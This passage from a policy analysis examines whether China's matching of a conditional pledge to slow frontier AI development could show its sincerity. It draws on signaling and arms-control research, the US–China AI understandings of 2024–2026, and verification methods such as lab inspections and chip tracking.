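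His participants judged threats between unnamed countries, and American officials may judge a Chinese promise differently. Still, the result for large sunk costs is worrying, because if officials are also impressed by sacrifice, an insincere Chinese government could win their trust with a sacrifice it would be happy to make.

### Why a threat is easier to prove than a promise

Fearon and Quek were mostly interested in threats. A government making a threat wants to look more willing to fight than its rival thought, while a government offering reassurance wants to look less dangerous. Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder, for three reasons.

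When a rising country threatens to fight, its rival can expect it to be even more willing to fight once it is stronger. Peaceful behavior is a less reliable guide to what a rising country will do later. The country may be peaceful by nature, or it may be hostile and waiting, since revealing its aims too early could provoke its rival into holding it down. Yoder thinks this is why Americans found China so hard to read in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with American-led institutions, but it would have had good reason to do so even if it meant to overturn them later. A match from a temporary complier would be hard for Americans to interpret for the same reason.

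Honest threats are also less risky than honest reassurance. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to, and if he buys weapons to prove he means it, he can use them in the war. A peaceful country that disarms to prove its intentions becomes more vulnerable to the rival it is trying to reassure and to everyone else, so it may decide that the proof isn't worth the danger. A hostile country can then pass for a peaceful one more easily, because it only has to copy the modest gestures that peaceful countries are willing to make.

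Yoder concludes that an arms control agreement is a credible sign of good intentions only if it favours the side judging the signal. Otherwise a hostile country might sign it to get ahead. This is a problem for a conditional pledge, whose appeal is that each side accepts a corresponding limit. Because equal terms are easier for Beijing to accept, its acceptance is weaker evidence of good intentions.

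Public promises may not help much either. Yoder cites experiments in which voters either did not punish leaders for breaking assurances or punished them less than for backing down from threats. Voters who distrust a foreign rival may not mind when their leader breaks a promise to it. However, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which public disapproval could make assurances credible.

Yoder's third reason is that the interest behind a friendly or unfriendly act is often unclear. China's claims in the South China Sea could be driven by natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and Americans care much more about some of these than others. In a dispute that both sides acknowledge, each wants the other to know what it values most, so that it gets the right concessions. But a country offering reassurance has reason to be vague or to mislead.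 If Beijing matched an AI pledge, it could claim to fear losing control of AI when it mainly wanted relief from export controls, and the match would look the same either way.

### Starting with something smaller

Yoder thinks reassurance is difficult but possible. The best-known account of how it can succeed is Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which concluded that trustworthy countries can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. This is Spence's condition again, with risk as the burden of sending the signal.

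Kydd's method splits the bargain into two rounds, with less at stake in the first. Yoder and Haynes (2020) present a version with simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A sincere government gets 2 when both governments cooperate and 1 when it exploits a cooperative partner. For an insincere government, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 if its partner exploits it and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The first-round payoffs are some fraction or multiple of these. Each government sees the other's first-round choice before choosing again.

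Suppose each government puts the chance that the other is sincere at one in four, and the first round matters three-quarters as much as the second. An insincere government could cooperate in the first round, hoping to exploit its partner in the second. It would gain 0.75 and then 2 if the partner is sincere, but lose 0.75 if the partner is insincere, for an average gain of about 0.13 (0.25 × 2.75 − 0.75 × 0.75). If it tried to exploit its partner in the first round instead, it would gain about 0.38 on average (0.25 × 1.5), so it does that and reveals that it is insincere.

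A sincere government has less to gain from exploiting its counterpart early. Its average payoff is about 0.31 if it cooperates in the first round and 0.19 if it doesn't. So only sincere governments cooperate in the first round, and two sincere governments that meet can trust each other in the second.

The first round must be the right size to separate the two types. With these payoffs and the same one-in-four level of trust, it must matter at least half as much as the second round and no more than equally. If it is too small, an insincere government will behave well to reach the second round, and if it is too large, a sincere government won't take the risk. Kydd's main reason for optimism is that a suitable size exists however little the two governments trust each other. But when the chance of sincerity falls to one in ten, the first round must matter between 20 and 25 per cent as much as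 the second, which is a narrow range to hit for negotiators who can't measure any of these quantities.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, players identified trustworthy partners best when the first round was moderately important, but the effect was much smaller than the model implied. Pairs who would both have gained from cooperation often failed to achieve it. Low initial trust made failure more likely, which it shouldn't have done if the first round had the right level of importance. Governments might be more careful than laboratory players, but they also have much less reliable evidence about what their partners did.

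An AI pledge would also fit poorly with the assumption in Kydd's model that players can see whether their partner cooperated. A government that secretly broke the first agreement would gain from exploiting its partner and still enter the second round with a good reputation. Without inspection, even a first round of the right size would therefore fail to separate sincere from insincere governments.

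Kydd's model also leaves out changes in power. Yoder and Haynes point to later work suggesting that reassurance can, in theory, still work when power shifts, but such shifts make the first round harder to design. In the model, an insincere government reveals itself because it can't resist an immediate gain. A temporary complier that is well behind in AI may have little to gain from breaking an early agreement. To expose such a government, Washington would need a trial agreement that a country in second place would be tempted to break.

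## When an insincere government could match at little cost

In the invented example, the insincere government lost only 1 by pretending to comply, while the sincere one lost 4 by actually holding back its companies. An insincere government's loss could be this small for several reasons. The pledge might require nothing new of it, or a breach might be hard to detect. The pledge's key terms might have no agreed meaning, someone else might take the blame, or the government might be free to leave at any time and keep what it had gained. A country that is behind may even benefit from a slowdown without breaking any rules.

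### A pledge that asks for nothing new

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, perhaps because they choose ones that are easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suggest this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*. They were responding to scholars who, in the early 1990s, saw the high compliance as good news. Those scholars thought that punishment hardly mattered, and that most breaches came from unclear wording, weak administration or events that no government could control. In the paper's example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She hears very few mistakes at concerts, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments choose their treaties too, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

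The school board member didn't measure how difficult the music was. The equivalent for treaties is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done without one. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The next agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. A Soviet government could have signed either agreement whether it wanted restraint or more missiles.

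An AI pledge could look strict but require little change. Suppose the United States and China promised that for one year nobody would train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, though both estimates are speculative. On those figures, an American company could reach the limit with a training run twice the size of Grok 4's, while Alibaba would need one about 67 times the size of Qwen3-Max's. If no Chinese developer planned a run that large that year, Beijing could accept the pledge and keep it fully without changing anything.

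By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit a thousand times lower. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much compute to train its R1 model, so matching the limit would require Chinese developers to give up training runs of a size they already carry out. That would be a substantial sacrifice, but it would not by itself prove that Beijing was sincere.

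Washington can't observe what Beijing would have done without a pledge. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions when governments sign or the trend in the years before as a substitute. Either could mislead in AI. A limit far above today's largest Chinese training run might start to constrain Chinese companies within two years. A limit that seems to demand a sacrifice might only describe what a shortage of American chips already forces on those companies. Unlike Beijing, Washington would have to guess whether a limit would constrain them.

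Negotiators can't easily fix this by asking for more, because governments have more to gain by breaking deeper agreements. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge 100 per cent tariffs. A treaty to cut the tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if a country that cheats can expect two rounds of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Negotiators who want a pledge to last therefore have a reason to ask for little, and years of compliance with such a pledge would be no better evidence of sincerity than the original match.

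### Forbidden work that looks like permitted work

A cheater's expected penalty depends on its chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in twenty, a penalty of 20 deters it no better than a penalty of 1 that it is sure to face.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, to find out why governments managed to limit only some of them. Inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If armed forces and businesses also use the technology everywhere, a close look reveals a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems, including drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites, in a "dead zone", and found that governments had failed to agree limits on almost all of them.

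How easily a technology can be monitored can change. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like a civilian launch pad, and the two governments could agree to limits without sending inspectors.

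AI research has no separate site, like a missile silo, for inspectors to check. Suppose a pledge forbids companies to use AI to automate AI research. Engineers at a Chinese company might use a coding model to repair a shopping app in the morning and to improve a training method in the afternoon, on the same chips. To tell the two uses apart, an inspector would have to read the code, which would reveal how the company's products work. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse that kind of access, and conclude that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges".

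Refusing inspections would not expose a cheater, because honest governments refuse them too. In the late 1980s, American officials said a ban on anti-satellite weapons would need on-site inspection, but they would not risk showing Soviet inspectors their own space systems. A sincere Chinese government could turn American inspectors away for the same reason.

"Insurmountable" overstates the evidence, however. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, but their study excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity. They also studied whether outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and an AI pledge could set a different limit, such as one on the size of a training run. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, claims that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Scher and colleagues think that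 computing power comes close, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors could find and monitor. To enforce their restrictions on research, they rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which seem much less dependable. An insincere government would therefore find it easier to fake compliance with a limit on automated research than with a limit on large training runs.

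### Words without an agreed meaning

The five naval powers that limited their fleets at Washington in 1922 did not define "naval base" or "fortification". According to Downs and colleagues, this made it hard to say how far Japan had broken its commitment not to fortify the Pacific islands it held under mandate.

The terms of an AI pledge would be easier to dispute. Suppose each government promised that its companies would not train "new frontier models". A company could keep training last year's model and give it a higher version number. Washington would call the result a new model, and Beijing would call it an update. "Automated research" might likewise mean only AI that chooses and runs its own experiments, or it might include an engineer accepting a coding assistant's suggestion.

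An insincere government can sign a vaguely worded pledge knowing which reading it will use, and if accused of a breach later, it can argue about what a word means. But a sincere government could end up in the same argument by accident, so the vagueness would make both the match and an apparent breach less informative.

Ambiguity about what a fortification was can't explain every discrepancy. Downs and colleagues point out that Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced, and that two American aircraft carriers weighed almost 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

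### Disobedient companies and secret projects

If China promised to impose a limit on its companies, Beijing could move the forbidden work into an army laboratory and still technically keep its promise. If an American promise covered only companies, the Pentagon could do the same.

If the pledge covers everybody, an insincere government can still blame a company for a breach. Suppose American intelligence discovers a Chinese developer training a model above the limit. Beijing says it knew nothing, fines the company and promises to supervise it better. A sincere government with an unruly company would do the same. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise regard a state's limited capacity as one innocent cause of a breach, and would recommend technical and financial help instead of punishment. That would be good advice if Beijing were sincere, but an insincere government would get the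 help as well as the model.

This excuse would be unconvincing for a well-known developer, because Beijing held back its companies' chatbots for months in 2023. It would be more believable for one of the country's many small developers. But one of those probably couldn't afford the chips for a training run above the limit, so the excuse would matter most for a pledge that restricted research methods.

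A government doesn't have to justify a secret project until someone finds it. Scher and colleagues assume that every party will want assurance that the others have no such project. They propose that governments search for hidden chips by combining supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. If nobody searched, a government could keep a project secret with little effort. Hiding a large project from this kind of search would take money and effort, and the government would still risk exposure.

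### Leaving with the gains

A government that intends to comply only temporarily doesn't need secrecy, because it plans to leave openly. R Street Institute gives the example of Japan, which withdrew from the naval treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits. The other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around rules that Japan no longer accepted. R Street Institute, which wants Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing, concludes that the arrangement favoured the country willing to abandon it. One case is limited support for that conclusion, but an insincere government clearly gives up less by joining when it can leave easily.

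For example, the two countries might agree to stop large training runs and allow either to withdraw at a day's notice. Chinese companies could stay below the limit for 18 months while building data centres, stockpiling chips and finding better ways to train small models. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what developers can get from the same computing power, and the agreement they propose restricts some research as well as training. If a pledge covered only training, Beijing could withdraw with more chips and better methods than it had at the start.

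American companies could use the time too, so China would gain on them only if it built or learned faster. A quick exit would also protect the United States, which could restart training runs as soon as China left. This would limit Washington's losses if China were insincere, but it would also make China's acceptance weaker evidence of sincerity.

### How far behind China is

Temporary compliance makes more sense for a government that can expect to catch up soon. The most careful recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers keep to themselves. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The gap had widened slightly since the previous October (*The Epoch Brief*,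 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute tested only cyber skills. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on a similar measure and was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

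OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, though, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, so "open-weight" doesn't mean "Chinese". Epoch AI's scores allow a rough comparison between the countries. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. That would put it five to eight months behind, but the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be much smaller or larger.

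These tests also cover only models that companies have released or shared with testers, whereas a pledge would govern development. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, objects that both Epoch AI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, use simple standard set-ups instead of the coding software that developers train their models to use. Results also depend on the skill tested. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

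Even so, all the estimates are in months. A government that is six months behind might think it worthwhile to pose as a partner while it caught up, but one that expected to need ten years would gain little by doing so.

### Catching up without cheating

Whether a slowdown helps the country behind depends on what the two countries agree to slow. Suppose the United States leads China by 8 points on a capability index and each country normally gains 2 points a month, so China is four months behind.

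| Terms | American lead after four months | When China reaches today's American level |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 8 points | After four months |
| Neither may go beyond today's American level | None | After four months |
| Both work at half speed | 8 points | After eight months |
| Both stop where they are | 8 points | Not while the agreement lasts |

If both countries accept the same ceiling, China can catch up without breaking the rules. A limit on the size of training runs works this way, because it stops whichever country reaches it first while the other can keep advancing. A government that planned to comply only temporarily could therefore match the pledge and keep to the limit, yet still be insincere.

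People on both sides of the argument accept that the United States could lose its lead this way. Scher and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose, and the R Street Institute warns that other countries could use American limits to catch up or pull ahead.

The table assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese companies learn from American models, as ChinaTalk argues, they would slow somewhat whenever American companies did. But a ceiling would hurt them less than the other terms would, because they could still copy everything the American companies had already released.

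A sincere government that was behind would also welcome a ceiling, so accepting one would do little to distinguish it from a government that planned to comply only temporarily. According to Yoder, the leading country most needs to know a rising rival's intentions early, while it is still strong enough to act on them, but the rival's good behaviour is least informative then. A match might at least rule out an especially impatient rival. Yoder notes that, in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently pursue their aims at once instead of waiting to win trust.

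### When a slowdown would cost Beijing more

If Beijing believed that Chinese companies would overtake American ones by 2028, an agreement for both countries to stop where they are would deprive it of that lead, and an agreement to work at half speed would at least postpone it. The temporary complier in the invented example lost only 2 by keeping the pledge, but a government confident of overtaking the United States might lose so much that it would refuse to make it.

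Vaynman and Volpe offer some support for this view. They observe that many scholars think rivals must be roughly equal before they will consider limiting their arms, and that China seems unwilling to do so until it catches up. This is weak evidence about AI, because they made the remark in passing and used nuclear missiles as their example. But it fits Salib's argument that Beijing would reject a deal that kept it permanently in second place.

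If Beijing did accept a freeze that it expected to deprive it of the lead, Washington would learn more about Beijing's sincerity than it would from a shared ceiling. A sincere or an insincere government would give up its chance of leading, but only an insincere one would be giving up the outcome it wanted most.

This works only if Beijing expects to overtake. Public estimates don't show that it is about to. Interconnects reports that the gap on Epoch AI's index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1, and more recent measurements differ on whether it is narrowing. Chinese leaders may know more than outsiders do about their companies' plans, or may just be more optimistic. But if they privately expected to stay behind, they would give up little by accepting a freeze, and it might stop them from falling further back.

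The freeze would also have to last. A government that hopes to take the lead in 2028 gives up very little by accepting a pause that it can end in 2027, especially if it spends the pause building data centres.

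## What the US–China AI understandings of 2024–2026 asked of each side

The United States and China have reached three understandings about AI since 2024, none of which limits frontier development. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. In Shenzhen that November, according to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

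An American official trying to predict how Beijing would treat a conditional pledge might start with this record. How useful it is depends on what each understanding required.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did one side match the other's conditional offer?** | No, they made a joint statement | No, they made a joint agreement, which each published in its own words | No, they reached an unwritten understanding, which Bessent described |
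| **Did either side have to change what it was doing?** | Probably not | Slightly: officials must meet and staff a channel | Unclear, because nobody has defined human involvement |
| **Could the other side see a breach?** | Probably not | It would see a missed meeting, but perhaps not an unreported incident | Rarely |
| **What would a breach cost?** | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty, and no agreed text to cite |

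### Lima: a promise each side might keep anyway

In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that a human being, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a China Focus essay by University of Kansas student Charlie Andrade, describes their statement as "both brief and non-binding".

A leader who lets a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons no longer controls whether his country starts a nuclear war, so Xi had good reason to leave that decision to humans even if Biden had refused to do the same. Andrade similarly argues in the China Focus essay that the two leaders could agree because neither government gains from an AI system deciding to launch. But a restraint that Beijing would choose on its own can't show whether Beijing would give up something it wanted in return for American restraint, which is what a conditional pledge would test.

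A government that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack might find the promise harder to keep, because it might want a machine that could retaliate within minutes. It could still make the promise and build the machine anyway, since foreign inspectors would have to examine its nuclear command system to find out. If other countries learned of the breach only when the missiles were launched, the damage to the government's reputation would hardly matter.

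### September: one agreement in two versions

The September agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published its own version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The versions are nearly identical, and each provides for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. But the White House used "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council used "AI".

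The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, as Berkowitz reported. Asked about this on 26 September, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to *КМГ*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The ministry did not adopt the term, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced an agreement on artificial intelligence. The name is unimportant, but the White House had claimed more agreement than Beijing's own words supported. That is a reason for caution about Shenzhen, because most of the public evidence about it comes from the American side.

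Beijing seems to have accepted a format that Washington preferred. Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* cites Reuters and New York Times reports that the arrangement was closer to the Americans' narrow, bilateral approach than to the broad, multilateral one China had promoted. When a foreign journalist raised this on 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. So Beijing could accept the bilateral format without giving up its multilateral approach.

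China also had reasons to agree to the AI dialogue that had little to do with AI's dangers. Its commerce ministry presented the dialogue as one result of trade consultations held from 20 to 23 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the dialogue, also lead the trade talks (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Trump and Xi had already agreed to set up a board to work out tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, The Straits Times reported. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo called the AI dialogue integral to a constructive relationship between the two countries. A Chinese government that cared nothing about AI risk might therefore have agreed to the dialogue just to protect the rest of that relationship.

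The agreement requires officials to attend meetings and respond on the channel, but it does not restrict what companies build. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Later sessions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

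A government that meant to win the AI race would want help with these problems too. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He wrote that it was unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. A government that planned to cheat, or to comply only temporarily, would benefit as much as a sincere one from a way to prevent that misunderstanding.

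Washington would notice if Beijing cancelled a meeting or left a call unanswered, but it might not notice if Beijing kept quiet about an incident, and it would struggle to call that a breach. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which kinds of incident called for using the channel and what notice each side owed the other. In November, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking whether an "incident" could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel (The Straits Times).

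Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made limited use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Apart from losing the hotline, Beijing apparently suffered no particular consequence. If it ever stopped answering the AI channel, the reason might likewise have more to do with a dispute over Taiwan than with its intentions for AI.

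### Shenzhen: an understanding without a text

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

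Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of target, but "major military actions" might cover only the launch of a large attack. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, raises a similar question about whether a commander may approve a whole operation or must confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, an officer could give it in the morning and let the software choose targets for the rest of the day.

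A strict rule that an officer must consider every strike would require China's army to give up some of the speed it seeks from AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

The American armed forces would face the same problem. In September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand their use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Neither government has said that the Shenzhen understanding will change its military plans. Under a loose rule neither would need to change them, since an officer who approved each of the machine's recommendations after a two-second glance would still count as "involved". Liao worried that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure would come to depend on those recommendations.

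Outsiders would rarely see a breach, because a missile strike looks the same from the ground whether an officer or a program chose the target, and the evidence would be in the attacker's own records. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, and Centrum.cz found no published rules or method of checking compliance.

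As of late November, Beijing does not seem to have confirmed the understanding in its own words. Its foreign ministry's account of the meeting called on both countries to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, Centrum.cz reported, but did not mention limits on military systems. Xi may have accepted the military limit in private and preferred not to publicize a constraint on his army. Or he may have endorsed human control in general, which Bessent then described as something more specific. Bessent had an achievement to announce, but he also knew that Beijing could contradict him, so it seems unlikely that he made the understanding up.

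Whichever explanation is right, the omission makes the promise easier for Beijing to break, because its foreign ministry announced only the general principle. A government can claim to honour that principle while delegating a great deal to machines.

### What each government said about slowing down

Throughout the autumn, the United States made clear its reluctance to restrain AI development. Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September. Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times). On 10 November, Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

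Ten days later, CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the race. He called these two very different matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." According to Frudd, Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

Trump sounded somewhat more open to regulation after meeting Xi. He said both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he announced "joint guardrails". But he rejected rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he also said "whoever wins SI wins". The military limit that Bessent described would not conflict with these positions, because a company could train models as fast as before without giving them control of any weapon.

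Some American politicians wanted to slow AI development. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA. She was speaking for herself, so Beijing could not treat her appeal as an American offer.

Beijing said less about the pace of development. In September, Chinese state media and a foreign ministry spokesman criticised the calls for a slowdown, but those calls came from company executives and researchers, not from the American government. Guo's remarks about the dialogue concerned cooperation and the role of the United Nations. Beijing does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept a mutual limit on frontier development.

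The two governments also disagree about who should write any rules. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include the UN-led system that Beijing favours. The disagreement might not prevent a bilateral pledge, but it means that China is not accepting anything Washington has proposed when it supports global governance.

Beijing's failure to offer a slowdown is weak evidence that it would refuse one. Even a sincere government had little reason to offer one while Bessent was telling it to expect no American restraint. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent's department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.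 A Chinese official who already suspected that American talk of AI safety was a form of containment would have found some support for that view.

The restrictions did not stop the two governments from reaching the Shenzhen understanding. Perhaps they can keep AI safety separate from their technological rivalry, as Bessent suggested. Or the understanding may have required so little of them that neither had a reason to refuse. A pledge to limit frontier development would be a harder test, because it would restrict the rivalry itself.

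### No pledge to match so far

The two governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in the autumn. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI (iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)). The session had not yet taken place two days after the leaders met in Shenzhen. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November.

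No public report seems to have established whether the session took place or what it produced. The Chinese text gives the date of the promised exchange as "in November 2026", so a session on the 27th would have been on time. The American text gives it as "by November 2026", so on a strict reading the same session could have been late. A difference of a few weeks is unlikely to cause a dispute here, but the two governments would need to draft more carefully if the date marked the start of a freeze.

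As of late November, neither government is publicly known to have offered the other a conditional pledge to limit frontier AI development, or to have matched one in words or conduct. Whether Beijing or Washington would accept a mutual slowdown therefore remains untested.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump's confidence in the American lead had given the president more freedom to approve the talks (The Straits Times). If Chan is right, and Bessent was right in May that the same lead is why Beijing agreed to talk, a narrower gap could make both governments less interested in talking, and Washington might lose interest first.

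## Which terms make mimicry costly

The understandings of 2024–2026 required so little that any Chinese government could have accepted them, but Washington could attach stricter terms to a conditional pledge. In the invented example, a sincere government gained 2 by matching, a cheater gained 7 and a temporary complier gained 6. To make the cheater refuse, a term would have to reduce the cheater's gain by more than 7. To make the temporary complier refuse, it would have to reduce that government's gain by more than 6. In either case, the term could reduce the sincere government's gain by no more than 2, or the sincere government would refuse too.

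### Inspectors inside the laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposed "whole-lab inspection" about a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read staff messages, work logs and code, see what the company's chips were doing, walk around its data centres and question its employees. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, according to the commentary, so a company would mostly be giving inspectors access to systems it already runs.

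Inspectors with this much access could probably tell forbidden research from permitted work. They could read an engineer's code and ask him what it was for. Vaynman and Volpe thought the difficulty of telling the two apart would defeat any attempt to control AI. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power, and perhaps have AI agents search the rest of the records for anything suspicious.

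Suppose inspectors catch the cheater with probability q. If they do, the United States ends its own restraint, so the cheater loses the reward of 8, and sanctions lower its payoff by another 4. Its payoff is 7 if it escapes and −5 if it is caught, an average of 7 − 12q. Cheating stops being worthwhile when q exceeds 7/12, or about 58 per cent. This government would also refuse a pledge it had to keep, so above that threshold Washington could conclude from a match that it wasn't facing a cheater.

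A sincere government has no violation to hide, but it must let foreigners read its companies' files. It will match only if it loses no more than 2 from this exposure. The risk of a false alarm lowers that limit, because a government that inspectors wrongly accused would lose American restraint, worth 6 to it, and incur the penalty of 4. If the chance of this were 5 per cent, the average loss would be 0.5, and the sincere government could tolerate a loss of only 1.5 from exposure. If the chance were 20 per cent, it could tolerate none.

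The temporary complier passes every inspection, and it can put up with more exposure than the sincere government, since it has 6 to spare.

The 58 per cent figure depends on the penalty and on how quickly inspectors detect cheating. If the cheater lost the bargain but faced no sanctions, inspectors would need an 87.5 per cent chance of catching it. A penalty of 12 would reduce the required chance to 35 per cent. With the penalty of 4, the required chance would rise to 87.5 per cent if inspectors discovered the fraud only after the cheater had benefited from half of the American restraint.

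### Finding what nobody declares

Nobody has published a good estimate of q for an AI agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a system of checks is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations in declared laboratories but only 30 per cent of secret data centres, a cheater would build a secret data centre. It would then gain 3.4 on average, so it would match the pledge.

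Baker and colleagues, several of them at RAND, an American research organisation, therefore propose that inspectors account for AI chips. Each country would declare its large groups of chips and what it used them for. Inspectors would compare the declared work with measurements such as the chips' power use. If a company declared enough work for 6,000 chips and its meters suggested that 10,000 were running, the inspectors would ask about the other 4,000. They would also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to make it hard to divert a large number.

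Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain untraced. A secret Chinese project could use some of those.

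The chance of anyone finding the project would depend largely on its size. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

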